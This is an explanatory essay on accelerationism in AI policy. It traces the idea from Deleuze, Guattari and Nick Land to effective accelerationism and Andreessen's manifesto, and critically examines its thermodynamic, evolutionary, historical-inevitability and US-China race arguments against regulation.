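# Accelerationism in AI: the case against regulation and the split over whether AI will transform civilisation

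## What accelerationism in AI is and where it came from

Accelerationism in AI is the view that AI development should go faster and that governments should not slow it. The position took shape in the United States in 2022 and 2023, first among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter (now X) and then among venture capitalists. Its main opponents are safety advocates, who want limits on AI development to reduce severe risks. Accelerationists call them "doomers" or "decels" (short for "decelerationists").

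Accelerationists agree about policy much more than they agree about the technology. Some think of AI as one more product, which competing firms will sell and customers will learn to use, and which no more needs a special regulator than the spreadsheet did. Others expect AI to succeed human beings as the main form of intelligence in the universe, and would like that to begin soon. It is puzzling that both groups oppose the same bills, since people who expect a technology to change more would seem to have more reason to want some control over it. The second group therefore has to explain why nobody should slow a change of that size, which the first group does not need to do.

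### Product, electricity, or replacement

Part of the trouble is that people use the word "AI" for things of very different sizes.

A chatbot that drafts letters is a consumer product that leaves the economy much as it was. It may leak its users' data or give bad advice, but the law already has ways to deal with products that do.

Electricity was a general-purpose technology, one that nearly every industry comes to use. Such technologies have large effects, but slowly, because factories, offices and laws have to change around them. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, summarises the pattern that the scholar Carlota Perez found in steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and digital communication. A breakthrough goes largely unnoticed, and technologists build on it for decades until financiers take over and a speculative bubble grows and bursts. Society absorbs the technology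 into its ordinary habits only after the bubble bursts. Perez puts the whole cycle at roughly fifty years, which leaves a long time to notice and correct harms.

AI that does most human work would be a different kind of change. Electric motors replaced much of people's muscle work, but people still designed the motors. A machine that could also do the designing might speed up its own improvement, and the slow human part of Perez's cycle would shrink. This level includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person or group of people at nearly everything.

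Investors who call AI "transformative" may mean that it resembles electricity or that it will replace most workers, and they often do not say which. The difference matters for any argument from history. How societies adjusted to electricity is fair evidence of how they would adjust to a similar technology, but much weaker evidence of how they would adjust to machines that could do most of the work of adjusting.

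The ordinary-technology forecast is that AI will spread and that people can manage it as they managed earlier products and general-purpose technologies. Someone who holds this view may still think AI is very important, as electricity was. The transformation forecast is that AI will do most human work and remake the economy and society within years or a few decades.

Much of the policy debate concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because new and poorly understood abilities tend to appear in them first. The most serious worry about them is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. People both inside and outside the industry have raised this worry. In May 2023, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three of the main AI developers, signed a public statement warning of a risk of extinction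 from AI.

People can share a forecast about AI and still disagree about policy. The clearest case is that of accelerationists and effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and it has put much of its effort into AI risk. The two camps constantly attack each other. Yet the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both, argues in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". Torres may overstate the likeness, but many people in both camps do expect superintelligence and a civilisation that spreads into space. They disagree about whether moving fast makes a good outcome more or less likely.

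### From Paris to Warwick

The word "accelerationism" is older than the debate about AI regulation, and for most of its history it had little to do with public policy. Roger Zelazny used it in his 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*. The idea behind its later philosophical use comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. They suggested going further in the direction the market was already moving and, in a phrase they took from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process", rather than withdrawing from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do. Karl Marx had made a similar argument in 1848, when he said he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. In both cases, the hope was that speeding up capitalism would break it.

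Nick Land, a British philosopher at the University of Warwick, gave up that hope in the 1990s. He led a group there, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and electronic dance music. His short 2017 essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, sets out the doctrine plainly enough to follow step by step.

Land starts from the idea of feedback. A thermostat is a negative feedback circuit because it pushes a room back towards the set temperature whenever it drifts. In a positive feedback circuit, each change causes more change in the same direction. Land holds that modern history is a positive feedback circuit, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and their growth accelerates. As the loop tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself, which for Land includes what human beings want. He concludes that the process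 has no purpose except its own growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

In Land's account, artificial intelligence would let the process continue without its human host. His best-known line, from the 1994 essay *Meltdown*, is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The philosopher Vincent Lê, in an essay quoted at length in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), writes that Land finds this prospect joyous, and that all people can contribute to such a future is to get out of its way. Land also claims that because thinking takes time and events keep speeding up, by the time a society begins a public debate about acceleration, it is too late for the debate to matter.

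One can accept the description of a runaway circuit and still doubt the conclusion. People may be able to use a process for their own purposes even if it has none itself, as they use a river to mill grain. Land also reaches some of his conclusions by definition. He says that whatever can reliably feed acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", and infers that an anti-capitalist accelerationism cannot gain serious momentum. That definition can rule out calling a political programme "anti-capitalist", but it hardly shows that the programme would fail.

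The programme he was dismissing dates from 2013, when Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They wanted to keep the machinery that capitalism had built, especially automation, and use it to move beyond capitalism. The critic Benjamin Noys had already coined "accelerationism" as a term of criticism. A New Yorker essay on Land, *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, dates the coinage to 2008, and Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative* spread the term from 2010.

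The left-wing version did not last long as a movement. Land wrote in 2017 that it had already turned back into ordinary socialist politics. Noys (2025), writing from the left in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, reaches much the same verdict and finds that accelerationism survives on the right, among violent extremists and in the corporate world. The extremists use the word for provoking conflict to bring down the existing order. Apart from the word, this usage has almost nothing in common with the AI debate, and Lê argues that Land's writing from the 1990s is plainly opposed to it, since Land has no interest in preserving any human population. In the corporate world, the word returned as "effective accelerationism".

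### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began as something close to a joke. Know Your Meme traces the earliest posts to May 31 and June 1, 2022, when a handful of friends on Twitter announced that they had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". The name is a play on effective altruism. One of the friends, who posted as Beff Jezos, later admitted to The New Atlantis that his announcement had been partly a "shitpost", a post made to provoke.

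Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former quantum-computing engineer at Google. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. By then he had founded Extropic, a startup that makes hardware for AI, according to *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023). He therefore has both a philosophical and a commercial interest in the fast growth of AI.

The doctrine followed within weeks, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord (also a pseudonym) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. In this list of short propositions, they argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy. They credit Land for the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, keep his term "technocapital singularity" for the end point, and share his conviction that no central authority can steer so complex a process.

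Most importantly, it drops Land's nihilism. Land sees growth with no meaning beyond itself, but the *Notes* treat the growth of civilisation and intelligence as good, and call the direction of the process the "will of the universe". They also urge readers to build companies, oppose heavy regulation and speed the process along, whereas Land's reader can at most stand aside.

e/acc's break with Land over the place of human beings is less complete than its cheerful tone suggests. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some of the movement, including Beff Jezos, call themselves post-humanists and think that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Land would agree with most of this, though not with its optimism. The founders do say that they want AI to serve human welfare. Bayeslord has insisted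 that e/acc supports alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend, and objects only to letting fear direct the technology. The *Notes* don't address whether somebody can care about human welfare and be indifferent to whether humans continue to exist.

For most of a year, few people outside Twitter noticed e/acc. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked governments to impose a pause if the companies would not. More than a thousand people signed at the start, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The New Atlantis attributes e/acc's sudden popularity to this episode and others like it. The builders were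 now asking for restraint, whereas in earlier technological revolutions they had been advocates and the doubts had come from others. Many people in the tech industry, including some who had nothing to do with AI, saw this as a loss of nerve.

Several of them added "e/acc" to their online profiles. They included Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, the science investor Jim O'Neill, and Marc Andreessen, whose support mattered most. Andreessen co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. Since 2009 he has run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. On October 16, 2023, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which declares a belief in accelerationism and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Its closing list of more than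 fifty "patron saints" includes Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land alongside Adam Smith and Andy Warhol.

Andreessen borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" and reverses its meaning. "The techno-capital machine works for us," he writes, adding that people have always been the masters of technology and always will be. Land had said that people were the host and never the master. The manifesto is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's post-humanism, because it describes a future in which 50 billion or more people live on several planets.

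Andreessen's manifesto also contains both forecasts, within a few pages of each other. One passage compares a chatbot to a bottle of Coke, a browser or a smartphone, a product that is the same for rich and poor. Comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, is supposed to guarantee high employment "regardless of the level of technology", and change "only happens on the margin". Elsewhere, the manifesto says that an "intelligence takeoff" is about to expand human powers to unimagined heights, and that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. Andreessen might answer that many marginal changes add up to a takeoff, and the manifesto does say that small changes across a wide margin can have big results. But he doesn't examine whether comparative advantage would still guarantee high employment during an intelligence takeoff,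 which is when that assumption would most need checking.

### Who counts as an accelerationist

By the mid-2020s, "accelerationism" no longer referred only to the ideas of Land and e/acc. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* uses "accelerationists" for everyone in Silicon Valley who wants AI's capabilities expanded as fast as possible, unhindered by government meddling or by safety concerns they consider exaggerated. It contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity without careful guidance, with leading OpenAI investors who think such fears are misplaced.

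The wide sense is the useful one for an argument about regulation because it groups people by the policy they support. It includes self-described members of e/acc, as well as investors and government officials who oppose AI regulation, whatever they call themselves. The roles of investor and official can overlap. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, describes Andreessen, an investor, as an official adviser to the White House.

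Accelerationism in AI also includes economists who argue for speed, though many come from a different tradition. Tyler Cowen warned in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the American economy had reached a plateau. In a 2019 article, he and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field to study where progress comes from. The article gave rise to progress studies, a movement concerned with housing, clean energy and the funding of science as much as with AI. It does not rely on a theory about the will of the universe. Calling an economist of this school an accelerationist describes their position on AI policy, whether or not they belong to e/acc.

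Many people who fit the description dislike the label, or dislike what others mean by it. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed Andreessen's manifesto, but in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* he prefers to call himself a techno-optimist and to define that word for himself. Samo Burja, a political scientist who writes about technology, complained when e/acc appeared that "accelerationism" had become a mere buzzword. Tan accepts the e/acc label but rejects the link to the older accelerationism. When critics drew that link, he replied that the movement's core was technological optimism, that he was a moderate Democrat, and that e/acc was nonpartisan. The blogger Xenogothic, speaking for the older accelerationists in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), found the reply funny because they had seen e/acc from the start as "a centrist accelerationism" and thought that a fault. An informal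 Twitter poll of e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right, which gives Tan some support. But such a poll proves little, and this one was taken before AI regulation became as partisan as it is in 2026.

Land is openly hostile to democracy, and critics sometimes treat a link to him as an argument against everyone who wants faster AI. The founding texts do name him and use his vocabulary, but this is thin evidence of what investors or officials believe. Andreessen cites Land but contradicts him on the main point, and someone can oppose AI licensing without having read either man. In an interview for Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land said he had "no idea" how far his influence in the technology industry went, and that he was not in regular contact with anyone there.

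## The claim that AI progress cannot be steered

Some accelerationists argue that slowing AI would be a mistake, and others go further and argue that it would be futile. If AI cannot be slowed, they can oppose regulation as unworkable without having to show that the technology is safe. The futility argument has been part of e/acc from early on. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the movement's manifesto's claims that technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and that "going back is not an option".

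Accelerationists have drawn on thermodynamics, the history of invention, and rivalry with China to argue that AI progress cannot be steered. These arguments are separate, so one could be wrong and another right. The argument about China supports only the narrower conclusion that one country cannot slow AI alone.

### Thermodynamics and evolution

The fullest version of the physical argument is in the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Put in order, its steps are these:

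1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns more of it into entropy (roughly, waste heat and disorder). The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation".
2. Life is a case of the process, because organisms that copy themselves use up more energy. Intelligence is a faster case, because it lets an organism find new resources within its own lifetime.
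3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and markets direct resources to the useful ones. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too, and belongs to the same process.
4. A population adapts faster the more variety it contains. Beff Jezos and bayeslord take this from a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher.
5. Regulation reduces variety. A regulated civilisation therefore adapts more slowly, and over a long enough time it loses to one that adapts freely.
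6. People should therefore help the process along and stop trying to slow it.

England's work does exist and is serious physics, so it is worth checking how much of the first point it supports. It builds on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose someone films a billiard shot. The balls slow down and stop, and friction warms the cloth very slightly. Played backwards, the film would show the cloth giving up its heat to set the balls rolling again. The laws of motion allow this, but nobody will ever see it. Crooks worked out how much less likely the backward version is:

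probability of the process ÷ probability of its reverse = exp(heat released ÷ kT)

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A process that releases 10 kT of heat, a tiny, molecular-scale amount, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This must be the origin of the claim in the *Notes* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy.

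But the formula compares a process with its own reverse, while the argument in the *Notes* requires a comparison between different futures. A path that absorbs energy is more likely than the same path run backwards, but not necessarily more likely than a quite different path from the same starting point. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes this point about England's theory, which it calls still somewhat controversial.

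England and two colleagues did derive a comparison between different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, the paper on which e/acc mainly relies, considered a system that some outside force keeps pushing, such as a mixture of chemicals under a flickering light. They asked which of two outcomes, A or B, is more likely after a given time. In simplified form, their answer is:

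ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B) = disorder + accessibility + average heat − fluctuation in heat

Each term on the right is the difference between A and B. A becomes more likely relative to B if there are more microscopic ways of being in A, if the barriers on the way to A are low, and if the system releases more heat on the way there. It becomes less likely if that heat varies a lot from one run to another. Dissipation (the release of heat) therefore matters, as the *Notes* suggest, but it is only one of several terms.

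Suppose, for example, that the route to A releases 5 more units of heat than the route to B, and everything else is equal. A is then about 150 times as likely as B. But if higher barriers on the way to A also lower the accessibility term by 8, the total is −3, and A is only about a twentieth as likely as B. Telling which case holds requires knowing the barriers, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a cell, let alone an economy. Perunov and colleagues illustrated the effect of heat with a single particle hopping between three energy levels, and they had to design the example so that the chance of hopping back was the same on both sides. They also pointed out that a driven system can release a lot of heat by cycling through the same states.

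The paper gives e/acc some support. It argues for a general tendency towards structures that formed by reliably absorbing and releasing energy, and adds that for things that copy themselves, this account and Darwin's "become one and the same". But it describes how a structure formed, and a structure may absorb a lot of energy while it forms and very little afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England making this point in 2015, when he wrote that the likeliest outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

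The problem is plainer in a later study, *Drive-specific adaptation in disordered mechanical networks of bistable springs* (2019). Kedia, Pan and colleagues, including England, simulated networks of 20 particles joined by 50 springs, each of which could rest at a short or a long length. They shook one particle back and forth. Under weak shaking the network stayed as it was, and under strong shaking it never settled. In between, it rearranged itself for a while and then stuck in a pattern that absorbed unusually little energy. When they changed the frequency, absorption jumped and the network rearranged itself again until it reached another pattern that absorbed little. An arrangement that absorbs a lot of energy shakes itself apart, so the arrangements that last are those that absorb little.

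Kedia and colleagues count this as dissipative adaptation too, and note that other systems come to absorb more energy over time. So the term covers both increases and decreases in energy absorption. If it applies to societies at all, a society that responded to a disruptive technology by damping its effects would fit as well as one that embraced it.

Thermodynamics also determines little about when things happen, and regulation mostly concerns timing. A stack of firewood can burn in an hour or rot over twenty years, releasing roughly the same energy either way. Physics permits both, but fire codes are still useful. In England's equation, speed depends largely on barriers, which can outweigh everything else. In this loose analogy, a law against training certain models without a test is another barrier.

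The argument also fails on the largest scale. England's result applies to systems driven from outside, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe is driving it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that even for planets, the amount of energy turned to heat is a poor guide to whether there is life. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it takes in and gives off about as much solar energy, yet nothing lives there. Most of the entropy that matter has produced so far is in black holes, so if the universe had a will to produce entropy, the way to follow it would be to put matter into black holes. The essay imagines a civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and diverts one small black hole to stop it merging with another. The diversion would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in many billions of years.

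### Fisher's theorem and what it counts

Fisher's theorem is easier to test because one can work it through with small numbers. In 1930 Fisher stated that the rate of increase in fitness of any organism equals its genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means how fast something multiplies. Variance measures how much fitness differs across the population, and is the average squared distance of each member's fitness from the population average. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari, 2025) shows that the exact rule is slightly different for a population that reproduces in separate generations, where average fitness rises each generation by the variance divided by average fitness.

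Suppose a population has two groups of 100, and members of the first leave 1 descendant each while members of the second leave 3. Average fitness is 2, and the variance is 1 because everyone is 1 away from the average. Under the rule, average fitness should rise by the variance divided by the average, or 1 ÷ 2, to 2.5. A direct count gives the same answer, because the next generation has 100 members of the first group and 300 of the second, and (100 × 1 + 300 × 3) ÷ 400 = 2.5.

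If the groups instead have fitness 1.9 and 2.1, the average is still 2, but the variance is only 0.01, and one round of selection raises average fitness to just 2.005. The first population gains a hundred times as much. The e/acc argument is right that selection achieves more when there is more variation. The same applies in business, where competition has little to select from if every company does nearly the same thing.

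The result holds only under conditions that economies rarely meet. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) splits the change in average fitness into two parts. The first comes from fitter types becoming more common and equals the variance. The second comes from changes in fitness itself, as the growth of each type alters conditions for all of them. The simple version of the theorem requires the second part to be zero, as it is when each type has a fixed fitness. If the fast group in the example eats up a shared food supply, so that everyone's fitness drops by 0.6, the average falls from 2 to 1.9 even though selection has worked exactly as Fisher described. Baez concludes that the change variance brings may not be progress.

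Even when average fitness rises, the result is not necessarily good for people, because fitness measures only how successfully something multiplies. A more contagious virus is fitter than a less contagious one. A company can outgrow its rivals with a better product or with a more addictive one.

The example is also uncomfortable for anyone who expects AI to compete with humans. The slow group shrinks from half of the population to a quarter after one generation, a tenth after two, and less than 4 per cent after three, while average fitness climbs from 2 to 2.5, 2.8 and 2.93. The mathematics is the same whether the slow group consists of inefficient companies or humans. Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who have no particular loyalty to biological life, might accept this outcome for humans. Most people to whom they recommend faster AI would want to know whether humans are the slow group.

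Regulation also probably does not always reduce variety. A licence that only three companies can afford surely does, but a rule that makes developers pay for the damage their systems cause leaves them free to build what they like, and may protect small companies from harm by a careless large one. Laws themselves can also vary. In a note to their own text, Beff Jezos and bayeslord look forward to many small "network states" with different systems of government, competing for members until several good models emerge. By that reasoning, they should also favour letting each American state pass its own AI laws.

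### From what happens to what should happen

Even if all of this were sound, and nature did favour whatever grows fastest, it would not follow that people should help. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that a conclusion about what is good cannot follow from facts alone and also needs a premise about value. A reader of the *Notes* made the same point in a comment, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The doctor spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. Even if the science is correct, it does not justify leaving her untreated.

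The argument in the *Notes* depends on an unstated premise, that more civilisation and more intelligence are good. Many people would accept some version of this premise, but the argument then rests on it, and the thermodynamics adds nothing. E/acc's supporters also have to defend the premise against people who care more about what happens to human beings than about the total amount of intelligence.

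It is also odd to urge people to assist an unstoppable process. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares this to falling out of an aeroplane, where nobody has to decide whether to obey gravity. If growth will happen whatever people do, e/acc is unnecessary, but if it depends on what they do, they have a choice and may reasonably ask whether they want that growth.

e/acc has a reply to this, and it is the most interesting part of the argument. An anonymous thread, reposted as *For people who don’t want to go to twitter, heres the thread*, argues that values are themselves products of selection. People get their values from their culture, and cultures compete. In the long run the values that survive are those that help the people who hold them to grow. A society that decides to resist growth will lose to one that does not, and its objections will disappear with it. The thread's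 author admits to "purposefully misconstruing" the word "ought", by using it for what is probable, but thinks that selection eventually makes the two meanings coincide.

This argument is hard to accept as an account of what is right, because it makes whoever wins correct and would have justified any successful conquest in history. It deserves more attention as a warning. A group that gives up a large advantage may lose to a group that takes it, and may not survive, even if it was right to give the advantage up.

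Holding back is dangerous mainly when the technology given up is very powerful and a competitor adopts it quickly. All of today's rich countries regulate medicines, aircraft and banks, and no unregulated rival has displaced them. Perhaps they would be richer without some of the rules, but they have plainly survived them. History is a better guide than thermodynamics to whether a particular technology and rival meet those two conditions.

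### "The future of AI is already written"

The best-known historical argument comes from Mechanize, a company that says it wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these "will only delay the inevitable".

People who claim that AI progress cannot be steered begin with the "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. In their view, people discover this order rather than choose it, and once the earlier steps are in place, the next one tends to follow soon, no matter who takes it.

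Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, February 14, 1876. *Progression of the Inevitable* also lists five inventors of the electric telegraph, four of photography and three of decimal fractions. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that inventions made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

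Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years yet had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. They see the same pattern in AI. They estimate from the chip maker Nvidia's sales that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

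This is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. Without Bell, the world would still have had telephones. So one laboratory or conscientious engineer can do little by declining to build something that others are free to build.

Simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence that laws cannot steer technology. No government had forbidden Hall or Héroult to experiment with aluminium, and both Whittle's and von Ohain's countries wanted better aircraft. These cases show what happens when many people want a thing and nobody stops them, so judging the effect of laws requires looking at technologies that governments restricted. Drawing lessons from a list of inventions is also a problem because the list omits whatever societies abandoned early or never paid anyone to look for.

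A fixed order of discovery also doesn't determine what people do with the discoveries. Economists call a process path-dependent if where it starts, or what happens along the way, has a lasting effect on where it ends. *Are technologies inevitable* examines path dependence because it matters for policy. The weaker the path dependence, the less a government can expect to achieve by favouring one line of research over another. Nuclear power shows that the use of a technology, at least, can vary a great deal. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, while Italy, which is next door, about as rich and had access to the same physics, closed its last ones in 1990 after a referendum.

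Barnett and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, gas and dams could generate electricity at a similar cost. They argue that a fair test needs a technology with no good substitute, and they propose nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them. They add that Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and that American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

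They treat human cloning as a harder case. Scientists have had the basic means for about a generation but, as far as anyone knows, no country has done it. They argue that this is because cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, so we can learn little from a single generation of restraint.

The technologies that people restrained may not have been tempting enough. But if the theory says this about every restrained technology, it risks fitting any outcome. It needs a measure of temptation that doesn't depend on whether people gave in. The essay offers a rough one, under which a technology should be irresistible if it brings a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else can provide. Nuclear weapons fit that description better than almost anything else, so they are the case to examine closely.

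Nuclear weapons support the essay's argument less than it suggests. No treaty prevented the bomb from being built, but eight decades after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while many more have the industry to make them. South Africa built several and then dismantled them. No government has used one in war since 1945. Security guarantees, inspections, export controls and fear all contributed, though historians can dispute how much each mattered. The outcome is far from a ban, but it shows that the spread and use of the weapons were not unstoppable.

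Attempts to restrict encryption failed. Encryption is software, which anyone can copy for free and carry across a border unnoticed, whereas a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and takes large factories to produce. Frontier AI partly resembles each. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and data centres that are difficult to hide, so a government can find the people doing it. But a finished model is a file, and once its developer has published it or a thief has copied it, restricting it is about as hopeless as restricting encryption was. The historical record therefore gives some hope for controls on training, but very little for controls on models already in circulation.

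Despite its title, the essay also concedes that "delaying or regulating" the use of a powerful technology "may be possible", and rules out only giving the technology up altogether. Few proposals to regulate AI ask anyone to do that. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, and licensing, testing and liability are all ways of delaying AI or regulating its use. Someone could agree with nearly every historical claim in the essay and still support all of these measures. Even a temporary delay can be worthwhile if it gives people time to prepare.

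To get from "inevitable" to "do not delay", Barnett and colleagues need to show that arriving sooner is better. They argue briefly that it would bring longer lives and material abundance. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts much of the first half of their essay but objects that the second half offers possibilities without evidence. The objection is fair, and it matters because inevitability alone doesn't show that sooner is better. Death is inevitable, and most people still want to delay it. There is reason to hurry full automation if it will be good, but reason to go slowly if it will be bad or if people might make it less bad by preparing. *Human agency at stake* likewise accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what limits human agency.

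In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects the determinism itself. He argues that people can practise differential development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. A government might, for example, pay for better defences against cyberattacks before powerful hacking tools become common. Differential development is compatible with a fixed order of discovery over centuries, since it needs only some freedom over a few years.

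The founders of Mechanize also seem to believe in such freedom. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If hiring engineers can make the outcome arrive sooner, other decisions can presumably delay it.

### The race with China

A worry about competitors survives from both arguments. Resisting a powerful technology is risky if a competitor adopts it, and in American politics that competitor is nearly always China. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) describes how the administration, once it treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security, can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous.

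The argument is easiest to examine as a game between two players, the United States and China, who each choose whether to hold back or race. Suppose each gets 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. In the table, the first number is for the United States and the second is for China.

| | China holds back | China races |
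|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and with these numbers the accelerationist is right that holding back alone is a losing move. Even so, the two countries would do best together by agreeing to hold back, if they can enforce the agreement.

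The table leaves out the risk that the race itself might cause a disaster that hurts everybody, which is why anyone proposed holding back. To include it, let X1 be the expected loss to each country if one of them races, and X2 the expected loss to each if both do. An expected loss is the size of the loss times its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 15 counts as 1.5. Both countries suffer the loss even if only one races.

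| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 − X1, 4 − X1 |
| **The US races** | 4 − X1, 1 − X1 | 2 − X2, 2 − X2 |

If China holds back, the United States should now do the same whenever 3 is greater than 4 − X1, or X1 is greater than 1. If China races, the United States should hold back only when 1 − X1 is greater than 2 − X2, or X2 − X1 is greater than 1. The first condition depends on how dangerous it is for one country to race, and the second on how much danger a second racer adds.

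| X1 | X2 | If the other holds back | If the other races | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Race (3.5 against 3) | Race (1 against 0.5) | Both race |
| 1.5 | 2 | Hold back (3 against 2.5) | Race (0 against −0.5) | Depends on trust |
| 0.5 | 2 | Race (3.5 against 3) | Hold back (0.5 against 0) | One races, the other holds back |
| 1.5 | 3 | Hold back (3 against 2.5) | Hold back (−0.5 against −1) | Both hold back |

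The row with losses of 1.5 and 2 is probably the closest to what many safety advocates believe. On this view, one country racing to superintelligence is dangerous enough that winning is not worth it, and most of the danger is there as soon as anybody races. "China will build it anyway" is then a good reason not to stop alone, but it does not justify refusing to seek an agreement. Each country wants to hold back if it expects the other to, and with these numbers it should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. An agreement therefore depends mainly on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

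Accelerationists can dispute the numbers. Someone who thinks the risk of disaster is negligible will set both losses close to zero, which restores the prisoner's dilemma. But this argument relies on a view about how dangerous AI is, and the race is not evidence for that view. The two governments may also estimate the losses differently, and a country that sees the danger clearly gains little if its rival does not see it.

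The game is also crude because it offers only two choices. A country that is ahead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead, so the size of the American lead matters. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind. A lead of months would leave time for a safety test that takes several weeks, but not for a pause of several years, unless something slowed China as well.

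Governments can affect the pace of AI progress to a degree. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), The Business Times cites unnamed sources on the Chinese developer Moonshot, which has been using American chips in data centres abroad. If Moonshot lost that access entirely, it would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more. Many people who say that nobody can slow AI down also support such controls, but these positions conflict. If chip controls work, governments can affect the pace of AI, and the open question is whose progress they should affect.

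China also places limits on its own companies, contrary to a common form of the race argument. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public services that could influence opinion. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

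None of this shows that Beijing would join the United States in slowing down. The 2023 rules are largely about political control of what chatbots say, and the export controls are partly about keeping an advantage. A government can regulate its companies tightly and still want them to win. But these measures show that China's leaders will accept some harm to their AI industry for other aims, and an agreement would require at least that willingness.

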